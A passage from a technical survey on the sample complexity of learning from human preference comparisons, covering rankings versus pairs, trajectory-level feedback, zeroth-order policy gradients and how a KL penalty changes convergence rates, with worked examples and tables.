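M-AUPO's upper bound implies that rankings of eight options need a quarter as many rounds as pairwise comparisons to reach the same error. The lower bound does not rule out a reduction to a sixteenth. The table applies these ratios to a project that would need 1,600 pairwise comparisons. It also includes the estimate from the exact variance, in which one ranking of eight is equivalent to 10.6 pairwise comparisons.

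| Method | Queries | Responses read | Binary judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1,600 | 3,200 | 1,600 |
| Rankings of 8, upper bound | 400 | 3,200 | 6,120 |
| Rankings of 8, exact variance | 152 | 1,210 | 2,320 |
| Rankings of 8, lower bound | 100 | 800 | 1,530 |

If each judgement takes the same effort, rankings save almost nothing, even in the best case the lower bound allows. Based on the exact variance, rankings would require 45% more judgements than pairs. They can still save labour when most of the effort goes into reading. By the same estimate, labellers would read 62% fewer responses, and they would read each prompt only once per ranking. Rankings therefore suit long answers to technical questions better than short clips or one-line replies.

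This calculation assumes that people judge responses in a long list as accurately as in a pair. Suppose a reward difference of 1 had only half its usual effect in a list of eight, so that people ranked the better response above the worse one 62% of the time instead of 73%. When rewards are close, information is proportional to the square of this effect, so the ranking would provide as much information as about 2.6 comparisons instead of 10.6. Showing the same eight responses as four separate pairs would provide more. The two methods would provide equal information if people ordered two such responses in the list correctly about 65% of the time.

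There is little direct evidence about how accurately people rank options in practice. Zhu and colleagues cite research on the limits of human memory and a 2003 recommendation by Saaty and Ozdemir to compare no more than seven options at once. InstructGPT's longest rankings exceeded that limit. None of the experiments in this section measured how people's accuracy or speed changes with list length.

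A possible compromise is to ask people to rank only their top few options. The Plackett-Luce model handles a top-k ranking by stopping after the first k draws. Someone who ranks the best two of eight responses chooses first from all eight and then from the remaining seven, without ranking the other six.

### Rankings in language model training

Tang and Feng (2025) tested this format in *Beyond Pairwise*, using a framework called ranked choice preference optimisation, which extends direct preference optimisation (DPO) to choices from larger sets. DPO trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

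Besides the Plackett-Luce model, they used the Mallows-RMJ model, in which only the order of the options by reward matters. Each option's probability of coming first is a constant φ times that of the next better option. With five options and φ = 0.5, the best comes first with probability 0.52, the second best with 0.26 and the worst with 0.03. In a pair, the better option wins with probability 1/(1 + φ), or 0.67 here, however large the gap in reward.

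The researchers generated several responses to each prompt and used a reward model to choose among them. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on two sets of test prompts. GPT-4.1-mini judged the trained model's answers against those of a version of GPT-4. The length-controlled column adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers.

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length control | Arena-Hard |
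|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% |
| DPO, all pairs from the top-2 ranking | 38.5% | 33.0% | 29.6% |
| Plackett-Luce, best only | 48.1% | 41.3% | 35.6% |
| Plackett-Luce, top 2 | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% |
| Mallows-RMJ, pairs | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% |
| Mallows-RMJ, top 2 | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% |

DPO on all pairs and the Plackett-Luce method with the top two used the same ranking data, so comparing them tests rank-breaking against the full likelihood. The full likelihood scored 9 percentage points higher on AlpacaEval 2 and 6 higher on Arena-Hard. The small loss of efficiency in Theorem 4.3 is unlikely to explain this gap. The theorem applies to a linear reward and a very large number of rankings, whereas this experiment trained a neural network policy directly.

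The table also shows that the choice of ranking model can matter more than the amount of feedback. Mallows-RMJ with pairs did about as well as Plackett-Luce with the top two, and knowing the second-best response did not clearly help Plackett-Luce. With length control, the best ranking method was less than one point ahead of ordinary DPO, so much of the improvement in the raw win rate may come from longer answers.

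Tang and Feng then varied how many of the top places the Mallows-RMJ method used from each ranking of five responses. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 51.2% with only the best response, 53.0% with the top two, 52.6% with the top three and 51.1% with the top four, which amounts to a full ranking. They suggest that lower places are harder to judge and add noise. However, the standard error of each figure is about 1.7 points, so the differences could be due to chance. The labels also came from a reward model, so the experiment doesn't show whether people find the lower places harder to judge.

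### Rankings from a vision-language model

An automated labeller makes rankings less laborious to collect, because it can rank several options in one call and does not get tired. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, used GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that takes images and text, to rank three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm by how close the arm was to completing its task. They trained reward models on these rankings, using both the full Plackett-Luce likelihood and rank-breaking, and compared them with models trained on pairs.

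The best Plackett-Luce configuration reached a mean final success rate of 86%, and it matched the oracle baseline on a drawer-opening task. Either Plackett-Luce or rank-breaking had the highest mean success rate among the preference-based methods in two of the three environments. In each environment, at least one of the three ranking sizes matched or beat the other methods. This comparison somewhat favours Plackett-Luce, which had three chances to do well, compared with one for ordinary pairwise training.

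Katkuri and colleagues also ran a preliminary test of how many queries each method used. The Plackett-Luce method used one query per training iteration, ordinary pairwise training used four, and RL-VLM-F, an earlier pairwise method, used eight. RL-VLM-F uses two queries for each pair, one to analyse the images and another to choose between them. A query that ranks five images processes more images than one that compares two, so the difference in queries overstates the saving in computation.

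## Comparing whole trajectories in sequential problems

In a task with several steps, such as Hopper's backflip, each answer compares two trajectories of H actions. This creates the credit assignment problem described earlier. It also widens the range of total rewards, because differences at each step can add up.

### One answer for H steps

The Bradley-Terry model now applies to r(τ), the total reward of trajectory τ. If the reward at each step is linear in known features, the total is θ times the features summed over all steps. Zhu and colleagues therefore let xᵢ be the difference between the two trajectories' summed features and obtain bounds of the same form as for single responses.

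If the same weights apply at every step, the number of unknowns does not grow with H. But comparisons can separate the effects of two actions only if the actions vary independently in the data. If Hopper always tucks its leg early after a strong push, the answers show only the combined effect of the push and the tuck.

Longer trajectories also weaken the error bounds because their total rewards can differ by more. If H = 10 and the rewards at each step can differ by up to 1, the totals can differ by up to R = 10. This lowers the curvature constant γ from 0.197 for a single step to 0.000045 and raises the factor 1/γ² in the error bounds from 26 to 485 million. If labellers instead compare two-step segments of the same trajectories, R = 2 and 1/γ² is 91.

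This is a worst case, in which one trajectory is better by the maximum at every step. If each step's difference were +1 or −1 at random, the total difference would typically be about 3, and the better trajectory would win about 96% of comparisons. These answers are still informative, but the bounds use the slope at a difference of 10.

### Comparing actions by their future value

A labeller can also compare two actions in the same state. If the answer depends only on the immediate reward, the range of compared values stays small, but a good action may bring reward only later. Alternatively, the labeller can judge each action by Q*(s, a), the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The labeller then prefers a to a′ with probability sigmoid(Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, a′)).

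This can keep the range small even in long tasks. If no single mistake reduces later reward by more than 1, R is 1 for any H. However, the labeller has to know how the best policy would continue. Someone comparing two chess moves would have to foresee perfect play after each, and imagining how an average player would continue would not give the same comparison.

Pessimism is also harder to build from action comparisons. With trajectory comparisons, a policy's value is θ times its expected feature total, so an algorithm that knows the transition probabilities can compute the lowest plausible value of any policy. Action comparisons estimate Q*, which assumes optimal behaviour after the current action. If a policy chooses the best first action and then a bad second one, Q* at the first step is still as high as it would be for an optimal policy.

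A policy's true loss is the sum of its shortfalls in the states it reaches, where each shortfall is the gap between the best action's Q* and the chosen action's Q*. A low estimate of the chosen action's Q* is therefore not enough, because the best action's Q* may also be uncertain. Zhan and colleagues note that Zhu and colleagues give no guarantee for action comparisons when the data cover only part of the problem, even with linear models.

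Zhan and colleagues prove a guarantee without pessimism by assuming that near-ties between actions are rare. Their method estimates the advantage of each action (its Q* minus the best action's Q*) by maximum likelihood and picks the action with the highest estimate. Because near-ties are rare, small errors rarely change the choice. The data must cover the states that the best policy visits and include comparisons of its actions with a broad range of alternatives in those states.

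### The preference-to-reward interface

Xu and colleagues described preference-based reinforcement learning as much harder than the ordinary kind, partly because standard methods such as Q-learning need numerical rewards. The method of Wang and colleagues from the previous section supplies those numbers through a preference-to-reward interface, P2R, which works as follows:

1. Start with a confidence set that contains every candidate reward function.
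2. Run a random policy once and keep the result as the reference trajectory τ₀.
3. Wait until the learning algorithm requests a reward for some trajectory τ. If τ has come up before, return the stored reward.
4. Otherwise, compute r(τ) − r(τ₀) for every r in the confidence set. If all the values lie within 2ε₀ of one another, return one of them without consulting anyone.
5. If they disagree by more, collect m comparisons of τ with τ₀. Find the reward difference that best matches the share of wins.
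6. Remove every reward function whose squared errors, added up over all the trajectories that labellers have compared, exceed a small threshold. Return the new estimate.

The returned rewards are relative to τ₀, but a constant shift does not affect which policy is best.

Theorem 4 applies to any learning algorithm that can tolerate small errors in its rewards. Suppose that it finds an ε-optimal policy from C(ε, δ) samples with probability at least 1 − δ, even if every reward is wrong by up to g(ε). With P2R, it finds an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − 2δ, using the same number of samples and a number of comparisons of order

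d² / (γ² g(ε)²),

apart from logarithmic factors. The theorem requires a known link function with slope at least γ, and a candidate set that contains the true reward. Here d is the eluder dimension of the candidate rewards, with an unknown constant added to each. It measures how many times a new trajectory can be surprising given the earlier ones, and for linear rewards it is roughly the number of features.

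The proof shows that P2R needs to consult people only a limited number of times. Every function left in the confidence set nearly matches the labellers' answers on all earlier trajectories. If two such functions still disagree about τ, then τ contains new information, which can happen only about d times. Each time, P2R collects m comparisons, where m is of order d/(γ²g(ε)²), so the theorem's total is about dm. After that, the learning algorithm can run for millions more episodes without more comparisons.

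The table applies this to an environment with 4 actions and H = 10, where labellers compare the immediate rewards of single steps. It assumes ε = 0.1 and a standard algorithm for finite environments, which tolerates reward errors of order ε/H. It omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Reward | States | Episodes | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate value for each state and action | 100 | 40 million | 41 billion |
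| Weighted sum of 10 features | 100 | 40 million | 26 million |
| Weighted sum of 10 features | 10,000 | 4 billion | 26 million |

P2R saves comparisons only when the reward is much simpler than the environment. If the reward depends on ten features, a hundredfold increase in states doesn't change the number of comparisons, but if every state and action has its own reward, the comparisons far outnumber the episodes. Even with ten features, P2R would collect about 2.6 million independent answers on each pair, which no real project could do.

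Wang and colleagues attribute the large number of questions to P2R's treatment of the learning algorithm as a black box. They also modify one algorithm to use each answer directly in its likelihood. For trajectory comparisons, this reduces the dependence on the reward's dimension from cubic to linear, but the number of questions then also depends on the environment's complexity.

Asking people about every sample would make the number of questions grow with training and force the algorithm to keep waiting for answers. Learning the whole reward in advance, as InstructGPT did, requires either data that already cover the important behaviour or a separate exploration phase. P2R uses neither of these simpler designs and instead relies on the learning algorithm to explore.

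### Coverage in fixed trajectory data

If the trajectories and comparisons are already fixed, no algorithm can explore. FREEHAND, Zhan and colleagues' pessimistic method from the section on fixed data, takes its confidence set directly from the likelihood and measures each policy against a reference distribution of trajectories. Their bound on the gap between a target policy and the learned one is of order

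(C_r / γ) × √(log(N/δ) / n),

where N measures the size of the reward class. The coverage coefficient C_r compares two errors for each candidate reward: its error in the target policy's advantage over the reference, and its root-mean-square error on the compared pairs. C_r is the largest ratio of the first to the second.

A cruder measure is C_tr, the largest ratio between a trajectory's probability under the target policy and its probability in the data. When the reference is one of the two distributions that generated the compared trajectories, C_r is at most √C_tr. Suppose there are ten steps, the target policy always picks the right one of two actions, and the data come from picking each action with probability 1/2. Each right action is twice as common under the target policy as in the data, so the complete sequence is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as common, and C_tr = 1,024.

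If the total reward is a sum over steps and the actions in the data are independent, C_r² is only 5. Under the bound, about 200 times fewer comparisons are then enough than if it depended on C_tr. This gain comes from the additive structure. Zhan and colleagues prove that if the reward can be any function of the trajectory, every method has a worst-case error of at least order √((C_tr − 1)/n).

They also prove that covering each state and action separately is not enough, even for additive rewards. In a two-step example, half the trajectories in the data use a strong push and then a weak one, and the other half reverse the order, so each action appears half the time at each step. The two kinds of trajectory have equal total rewards whether a strong push adds 1 at both steps or subtracts 1 at both. The comparisons cannot distinguish these cases, so the learner may choose two weak pushes when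 two strong ones would be better by 2.

In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) nevertheless prove a guarantee for trajectory preferences that needs only state-action coverage. The results are compatible because Zhan and colleagues allow any distribution over trajectories, whereas Ren and Xie assume that the data came from a single policy whose choices depend only on the current state. In the example, such a policy would also produce strong-strong and weak-weak trajectories, which reveal whether strong pushes help.

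Mixed recordings of a cautious driver and a bold one can violate this assumption, because each driver's early actions predict the later ones. The weaker coverage condition also doesn't help with text generated token by token, because the state includes all the text so far. The last state and action together are the whole response, so covering them means covering the trajectory.

### Collecting trajectories before any labels

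*Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) analyses an algorithm for learners that have access to the environment but a small labelling budget. The algorithm first gathers exploratory trajectories that would be enough to learn the hidden reward, then collects human feedback. When rewards are linear and transitions are unknown, it needs less feedback than earlier methods with guarantees. The paper also covers linear and low-rank MDPs, in which a small number of features determine the transitions, and includes a version for action comparisons.

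As Wang and colleagues warned, exploring without knowing the reward can take more interaction with the environment. This trade-off is worthwhile when simulation takes little compute and labels are expensive. Labellers can also work through the questions without waiting for training.

When the environment is unavailable, a simulator learned from earlier recordings can generate the trajectories. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses simulated trajectories designed to cover the best policy that the recorded data can support, so labellers don't spend time on clearly poor behaviour. If simulator errors alone reduce the reward by ε_T, reaching a total error of ε requires on the order of 1/(ε − ε_T)² preferences. With ε = 0.1, better data about the environment that lowers ε_T from 0.08 to 0.05 would reduce the number of preferences needed from 2,500 to 400, ignoring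 constants.

### Policy gradients without a reward model

Comparisons can also be used directly to choose which way to change a policy. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, change all the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction, run the old and new policies N times each, and ask M people to compare each pair of trajectories. They convert the share of people who prefer the new policy's trajectory in each pair into a reward difference, then average the differences. If the average is positive, they move the parameters in the same random direction, and if it is negative, they move them in the opposite direction.

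Suppose the new policy's trajectories win 60%, 50% and 45% of the votes in three pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward differences are 0.41, 0 and −0.20, which average 0.07. For a policy with two parameters and a change of size 0.1, the method multiplies this average by 2/0.1 = 20 to estimate a slope of about 1.4 in that direction. The multiplication magnifies any error in the votes.

The method needs several votes per pair because the sigmoid is not linear. If the new policy's trajectory is better by 3 in half of the pairs and worse by 1 in the other half, it is better by 1 on average. But its overall win rate is 61%, which corresponds to a difference of only 0.45. Converting each pair's votes to a difference before averaging avoids this error.

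Zhang and Ying's guarantee covers environments with random transitions and any known, strictly increasing link function. DPO, by contrast, relies on a formula that holds only for bandits and deterministic transitions. After T updates of a policy with d parameters, the distance from a stationary policy, one that no small change improves, is of order

Hd/T + d²√(log M)/√M + Hd√d/√N.

Such a policy is not necessarily the best one. Although the bound is polynomial, reducing each term to 0.1 when H = d = 10 takes 1,000 updates, 10 million pairs per update and a million votes per pair, before constants and logarithms. That is 10 quadrillion votes for a policy with ten parameters. In Zhang and Ying's experiments in random environments, the method did better than DPO and PPO.

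Random changes to a policy can also make it unsafe during training. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) require every policy they run to meet limits on harmful behaviour, including the altered policies used only to estimate a gradient. Labellers compare pairs of trajectories for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also judge whether individual trajectories are acceptable. The algorithm adds η times the logarithm of the remaining safety margin to the objective. The resulting push away from the limit is proportional to η/margin, so it is 50 times stronger at a margin of 0.01 than at 0.5. The algorithm uses cautious estimates of the margin to limit the size of each update.

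To reduce noise, the algorithm runs both policies in a pair with the same random seed, so their trajectories are identical until the policies first choose different actions. It also tests a separate random direction with each pair, whereas Zhang and Ying use one direction for all pairs in an update.

The algorithm starts from a policy known to be safe, keeps all its policies within the limits with high probability, and approaches the best safe policy. The number of human queries is of order ε⁻⁸ + d⁵ε⁻⁷, ignoring logarithmic factors. Chen and colleagues emphasise that the leading term, ε⁻⁸, does not depend on d, but it is the larger term only if ε is below 1/d⁵, or 0.00001 for ten parameters. With ten parameters and ε = 0.1, the d⁵ε⁻⁷ term is 10,000 times larger and comes to a trillion queries. In their experiments, which included a language model task, the method always stayed within the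 limits, while a standard alternative repeatedly crossed them but came closer to the best reward.

### Are comparisons fundamentally harder than rewards?

As the amount of data grows, error shrinks at the same rate with comparisons as with numerical rewards, at least when the total reward is a sum over steps. But comparisons can require far more data to reach a given error, and the algorithms with the most general guarantees are often impractical to run.

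The strongest recent case for comparisons comes from Mao, Fan and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Their algorithm, Recursive Trajectory-based Preference Q-Learning (RTPQ), has regret that grows as √T over T rounds for general function classes. The bound depends on a new complexity measure, the Dual Episodic Eluder Dimension (DEED), which accounts both for feedback on whole trajectories and for its comparative form. In a linear MDP, where rewards and transitions are linear in d features, DEED is of order dH and the regret is at most of order

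dH√T × max(H^1.5, 1/κ),

apart from logarithmic factors. Mao and colleagues describe this as near-optimal up to factors that depend on the horizon and the problem, and conclude that preferences are not fundamentally less efficient than numerical rewards.

The bound involves a problem-dependent constant κ, which appears to play the role of γ. With H = 10, H^1.5 is 32, but 1/γ is 22,000 if two trajectories' total rewards can differ by as much as 10. For d = 10, the bound guarantees an average regret of 0.1 after 485 trillion rounds. The guarantee would take a billion rounds if H^1.5 were the larger factor, but then total rewards could differ by at most 3.4, and the better trajectory would win at most 97% of the time.

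Ren and Xie analyze separately how many more trajectories are needed when feedback covers a whole trajectory instead of each step, and when it is a comparison instead of a score. With one numerical score per trajectory, their algorithm needs on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories for a fixed level of coverage, and they prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. For rewards at every step, the known lower bound is of order H³/ε², which is smaller by a factor of H, or 10 for a ten-step task. This gap arises even in an environment with a single state per step and two actions, so it comes only from merging H rewards into one number. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) had already shown that whole-trajectory feedback increases the number of trajectories needed by at most a polynomial factor in H under standard coverage conditions. Replacing scores with comparisons preserves the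 leading dependence on H in Ren and Xie's bound, but multiplies the bound by constants that depend on the comparison model over the full range of total rewards.

The amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps, H, when a trajectory's value is not a sum of per-step rewards. Suppose a ten-step proof is worth 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. If each step has two options, only one sequence in 1,024 succeeds, and comparing two failed proofs gives no information because both are worth 0. Ren and Xie prove that any offline learner may need on the order of 2^H scored trajectories for this kind of objective, even if the right action appears half the time at every step.

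Some of these algorithms are also computationally hard to run. P2R is efficient in small finite environments with comparisons of immediate rewards, but the planning step in FREEHAND is hard in general, and Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing its confidence set with a penalty in practice. Wang and colleagues point out that the algorithm in *Human-in-the-loop* is inefficient in general, even with finitely many states. Such algorithms have to search over all policies and all plausible rewards at once.

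Randomisation can avoid this search. The learner adds noise to its estimated reward and plans as if the result were true, which makes it optimistic often enough to explore. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) uses this idea to achieve polynomial running time in linear MDPs. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines randomisation with experimental design and proves regret of order √(d³T/γ), up to logarithmic factors. This is easier to compute than the method in *Dueling RL* (2021), but the regret bound is larger by a factor of √d, since the leading term in *Dueling RL* grows only as d√T. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) extends polynomial running time to a broad class of smooth nonlinear problems, with regret that grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

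## Staying close to a reference policy: what the KL penalty does to the rates

The guarantees so far concern only a policy's expected reward. Language model training usually adds a KL penalty, as InstructGPT's did, to keep the policy close to the reference policy it starts from. The penalty changes which policy is best and can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed to get close to that policy.

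### The penalised objective and its best policy

With π_ref as the reference policy and β as the weight of the penalty, the objective is

J(π) = E[r(s, a)] − β × KL(π, π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) over responses a drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Many papers write the penalty's weight as 1/η, so a large η means a weak penalty.

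The policy that maximises J is

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) × exp(r(s, a)/β) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for the reward, which gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting that into the objective gives, for any policy π,

J(π) = β × E[log Z(s)] − β × KL(π, π*).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when π = π*. The loss of a learned policy π̂ in this objective, or its penalised loss, is therefore

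J(π*) − J(π̂) = β × KL(π̂, π*).

This identity is exact. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) uses a version for sequential problems, where the divergence is between the distributions of whole trajectories.

### Why the loss depends on the squared error

Suppose the learner computes its policy from a fitted reward r̂ whose error is f = r̂ − r. The learned policy is then proportional to π* × exp(f/β). If f is small compared with β, the divergence is about Var(f)/(2β²), so

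penalised loss ≈ Var(f) / (2β).

The variance is over π*'s responses to each prompt, averaged over prompts. A reward error that is the same for every response to a prompt has zero variance, so the constant that comparisons leave undetermined does not contribute to the variance.

For example, take a prompt with two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy. The true reward gap is 1, the estimated gap is 1.2 and β = 1. The best policy gives the better response with probability sigmoid(1) = 0.731, and the learned policy gives it with probability sigmoid(1.2) = 0.769. The penalised loss is

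0.769 × log(0.769/0.731) + 0.231 × log(0.231/0.269) ≈ 0.0037.

The variance formula gives 0.0039. If the estimated gap is 1.1, the error is half as large and the loss falls to 0.00095, about a quarter of its previous value.

With the KL penalty, the loss is proportional to the squared estimation error, which falls as 1/n, because the objective is flat at its maximum. Near π*, a small shift of probability towards the better response raises the expected reward and the KL penalty by almost the same amount. Without the penalty, the policy jumps from one response to another as soon as their estimated order changes. If two rewards differ by about 1/√n, the typical size of the estimation error, the learner often picks the wrong response and loses about 1/√n. Reducing the loss tenfold then takes a hundred times as many comparisons, instead of ten times as many with the penalty.

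### Bounds for learning from comparisons

Earlier work on the penalised objective, including *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, bounded the loss by the size of the reward error without using this curvature, which gives the same 1/ε² rate as without a penalty. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) bounded the loss by the squared error instead and proved that on the order of 1/(βε) comparisons are enough when ε is small.

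Their algorithm collects comparisons in two stages:

1. Sample responses from the reference policy, ask labellers to compare them, fit a reward by maximum likelihood and compute the best penalised policy for that reward.
2. Sample new responses from this intermediate policy, collect more comparisons, refit the reward to all the data and return the best penalised policy for the new fit.

With N candidate reward functions and a reward range of R, the two stages need comparisons of order

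exp(R) × D² log(N)/β² and exp(R) × log(N)/(βε).

The coverage coefficient D² compares a candidate's largest squared error on any single response with its average squared error over the reference policy's responses, after removing the constant for each prompt. For a linear reward with d features, a well-chosen reference policy can reduce D² to order d.

The first stage reduces the reward error below β on every response. The intermediate policy then gives each response at least 1/55 of the probability it has under any policy relevant to the proof. Comparisons from the intermediate policy are therefore informative regardless of D², so coverage affects only the first stage.

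Suppose β = 0.1 and D² = 10, leaving out constants, logarithms and exp(R). The first stage takes 1,000 comparisons. The second takes 1,000 for a penalised loss of 0.01 and 10,000 for a loss of 0.001. If D² multiplied the second term, as coverage does in most earlier bounds, the second stage would take 10,000 and 100,000 comparisons instead.

This design is fairly easy to follow because it needs only one extra round of labelling and no human answers during training. But D² has to cover every response the reference policy could give. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, warn that this kind of coverage constant can be arbitrarily large. Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound that needs coverage only of policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference, but in that bound the coverage coefficient multiplies 1/(βε).

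Their lower bound is of order

min(log(N)/(βε), log(N)/ε²),

for β below 1/4 and ε below 1/256. No algorithm can therefore improve on the 1/(βε) rate in the worst case, and the penalty stops helping once β is smaller than ε.

When the comparisons are fixed in advance, pessimism gives a similar rate, and the data need to cover only the policy that maximises the penalised reward. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves this for numerical rewards, shows that the dependence on coverage is unavoidable, and extends the approach to comparisons.

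### Logarithmic regret

A quadratic loss has an even larger effect on regret. As in the analysis of APO, the squared uncertainties of a learner's choices add up to about d log T over T rounds. Penalised regret sums these squares, divided by β, so it grows only logarithmically, whereas ordinary regret sums the uncertainties themselves and can reach order √(dT log T). Between 10,000 and a million rounds, √T grows tenfold, while log T grows by 50%.

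Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, proved such a bound without a coverage assumption. It is of order

(d_E/β) × log(NT),

where d_E is the eluder dimension of the candidate rewards.

The exact loss depends on the squared error averaged over a policy somewhere between π̂ and π*, but the learner observes responses only from π̂. Zhao and colleagues solve this mismatch in their proof with optimism. If the estimated reward is never below the true one, the loss is at most 1/β times the squared error averaged over responses from π̂, which can be bounded using the observed data.

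The theorem assumes that the learner observes numerical rewards. Zhao and colleagues expect known techniques to extend it to comparisons. They also prove logarithmic regret for sequential problems, with an extra factor of H².

For a single prompt with K possible responses and numerical rewards, Ji and colleagues proved nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the regret over T rounds. When the penalty weight β is above √(K/T), the upper bound is of order (K/β) log²T and the lower bound is of order (K/β) log T. Below that threshold, the regret is of order √(KT), the same as without a penalty. With 10 responses and 100,000 rounds, the threshold is 0.01.

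### Why greedy sampling is enough

Here, greedy sampling means computing the best KL-penalised policy for the fitted reward, with no bonus or penalty for uncertainty. The resulting policy is still random, unlike the greedy policy that failed on fixed data.

In each round, the algorithm in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, gets a comparison of the two and refits the reward. It has logarithmic regret under both the Bradley-Terry model and general preferences, which need not fit any reward.

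The proof relies on a limit to how far the best penalised policy can be from the reference policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for every candidate reward, the best policy gives each response between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β) times its reference probability. The reference policy therefore keeps producing every response that could matter, so the learner doesn't have to seek out uncertain ones.

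This exploration becomes very weak when β is small. The factor exp(1/β) is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1, and it multiplies the regret bound. With fixed data, the greedy method needs comparisons of order

(1/β) × exp(2/β) × C × log(N)/ε,

where C measures how well the data cover pairs of responses from the reference policy. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises this bound by a factor of about 660 million.

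The condition on C also explains how a penalty can protect against an overrated response, which it does only if the reference policy rarely gives that response. In the earlier example of responses A, B and C, a single win put C's estimated reward 4 above that of A. Suppose the reference policy gives C with probability 0.0001 and otherwise gives A and B equally often. With β = 1, the learned policy gives C less than 1% of the time. If the reference policy instead gave all three equally often, the learned policy would give C about 98% of the time.

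In simulations with six responses and five features, greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than optimistic methods and a similar growth rate. The simulations used β = 1, where the exponential factor is small, so they provide little evidence about weaker penalties. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) studies how the choice between greedy and optimistic methods depends on β. For greedy sampling under a strong penalty, it proves a regret bound that grows only as a power of log T and does not depend explicitly on the eluder dimension. As the penalty weakens, the policy becomes less random, and deliberate exploration can give a better guarantee.

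### When none of the candidate rewards is correct

All these results assume that the true reward is among the candidates. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, drop this assumption. Let ζ be the largest error that the best candidate makes on any prompt and response. The regret bound for an optimistic algorithm then gains a term of order

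Tζ²/β.

The average penalised loss per round no longer approaches zero, and the bound on it levels off at order ζ²/β. If ζ = 0.1, ζ²/β is 0.01 at β = 1 and 0.1 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01 it is 1, the whole range of the reward, so the bound guarantees nothing.

Longer tasks are much more sensitive because the extra term is of order H³Tζ²/β for H steps. With H = 10, ζ = 0.1 and β = 1, that comes to 10 per round, which equals the highest possible total reward.

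Since ζ is a maximum, it is large for a reward model that badly overrates one strange response, even if the model is accurate on almost every other response. The algorithm needs to know ζ in advance, although Hong and colleagues suggest running it with several candidate values and selecting among them. They assume numerical rewards with well-behaved noise and leave learning from comparisons to future work. They also cite evidence that a KL penalty may fail to protect the policy when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are too common.

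### What happens as β shrinks

The fast rate applies to the penalised objective, which depends on β. Lowering β brings the best penalised policy closer to the policy with the highest true reward, but makes that penalised policy harder to learn. The table shows this for the earlier example of two responses with a reward gap of 1. The last column uses the rate 1/(ε × max(ε, β)) with ε = 0.01 and leaves out all other factors.

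| β | Probability of the better response under π* | True reward that π* gives up | Penalised loss of the reference policy | Comparisons for a penalised loss of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.012 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.120 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.431 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.493 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.499 | 10,000 |

At β = 10, the reference policy has a penalised loss of only 0.012 without any data, even though it picks the worse response half the time. A guarantee of 0.01 would therefore be almost worthless. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) raises the same issue for sequential problems. Its bound contains an exponential factor that becomes harmless if β is of order H². But with a penalty that strong, the reference policy may already be accurate enough.

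At β = 0.1, the example gets both a fast rate and almost the full reward because the better response is common under the reference policy. In general, the best penalised policy can fall short of the maximum true reward by as much as β × log(1/p), where p is the reference probability of the highest-reward response. If that response has 100 tokens and each has probability 0.5, log(1/p) is 69, and the bound at β = 0.1 is 6.9. The actual shortfall may be much smaller if other good responses are more common.

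Liu considers someone who uses the penalty only to achieve a high true reward. With a uniform reference policy over A responses, keeping the shortfall in true reward below ε requires β to be about ε/log(A). For A = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, β is about 0.0014, which is smaller than ε, so the required amount of data returns to order 1/ε².

Liu also observed the change of rate in a simulation. The learner knew the rewards but had to estimate the transitions of a small environment with an effective horizon H of 40 steps. For all four values of β tested, the loss fell as 1/√n at first and as 1/n once n exceeded order H³/β². This threshold is about 64,000 samples for each state and action at β = 1, and 6.4 million at β = 0.1.

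### Penalised loss and true reward

Even at a fixed β, the change in true reward can be larger than the penalised loss. Suppose the estimated gap in the two-response example is 0.8 instead of 1.2. With β = 1, the learned policy gives the better response with probability 0.690, compared with 0.731 under π*. Its penalised loss is 0.0042, but its expected true reward is 0.041 lower than that of π*, a difference about ten times as large. Halving the error reduces the penalised loss to about a quarter, but only halves the difference in true reward.

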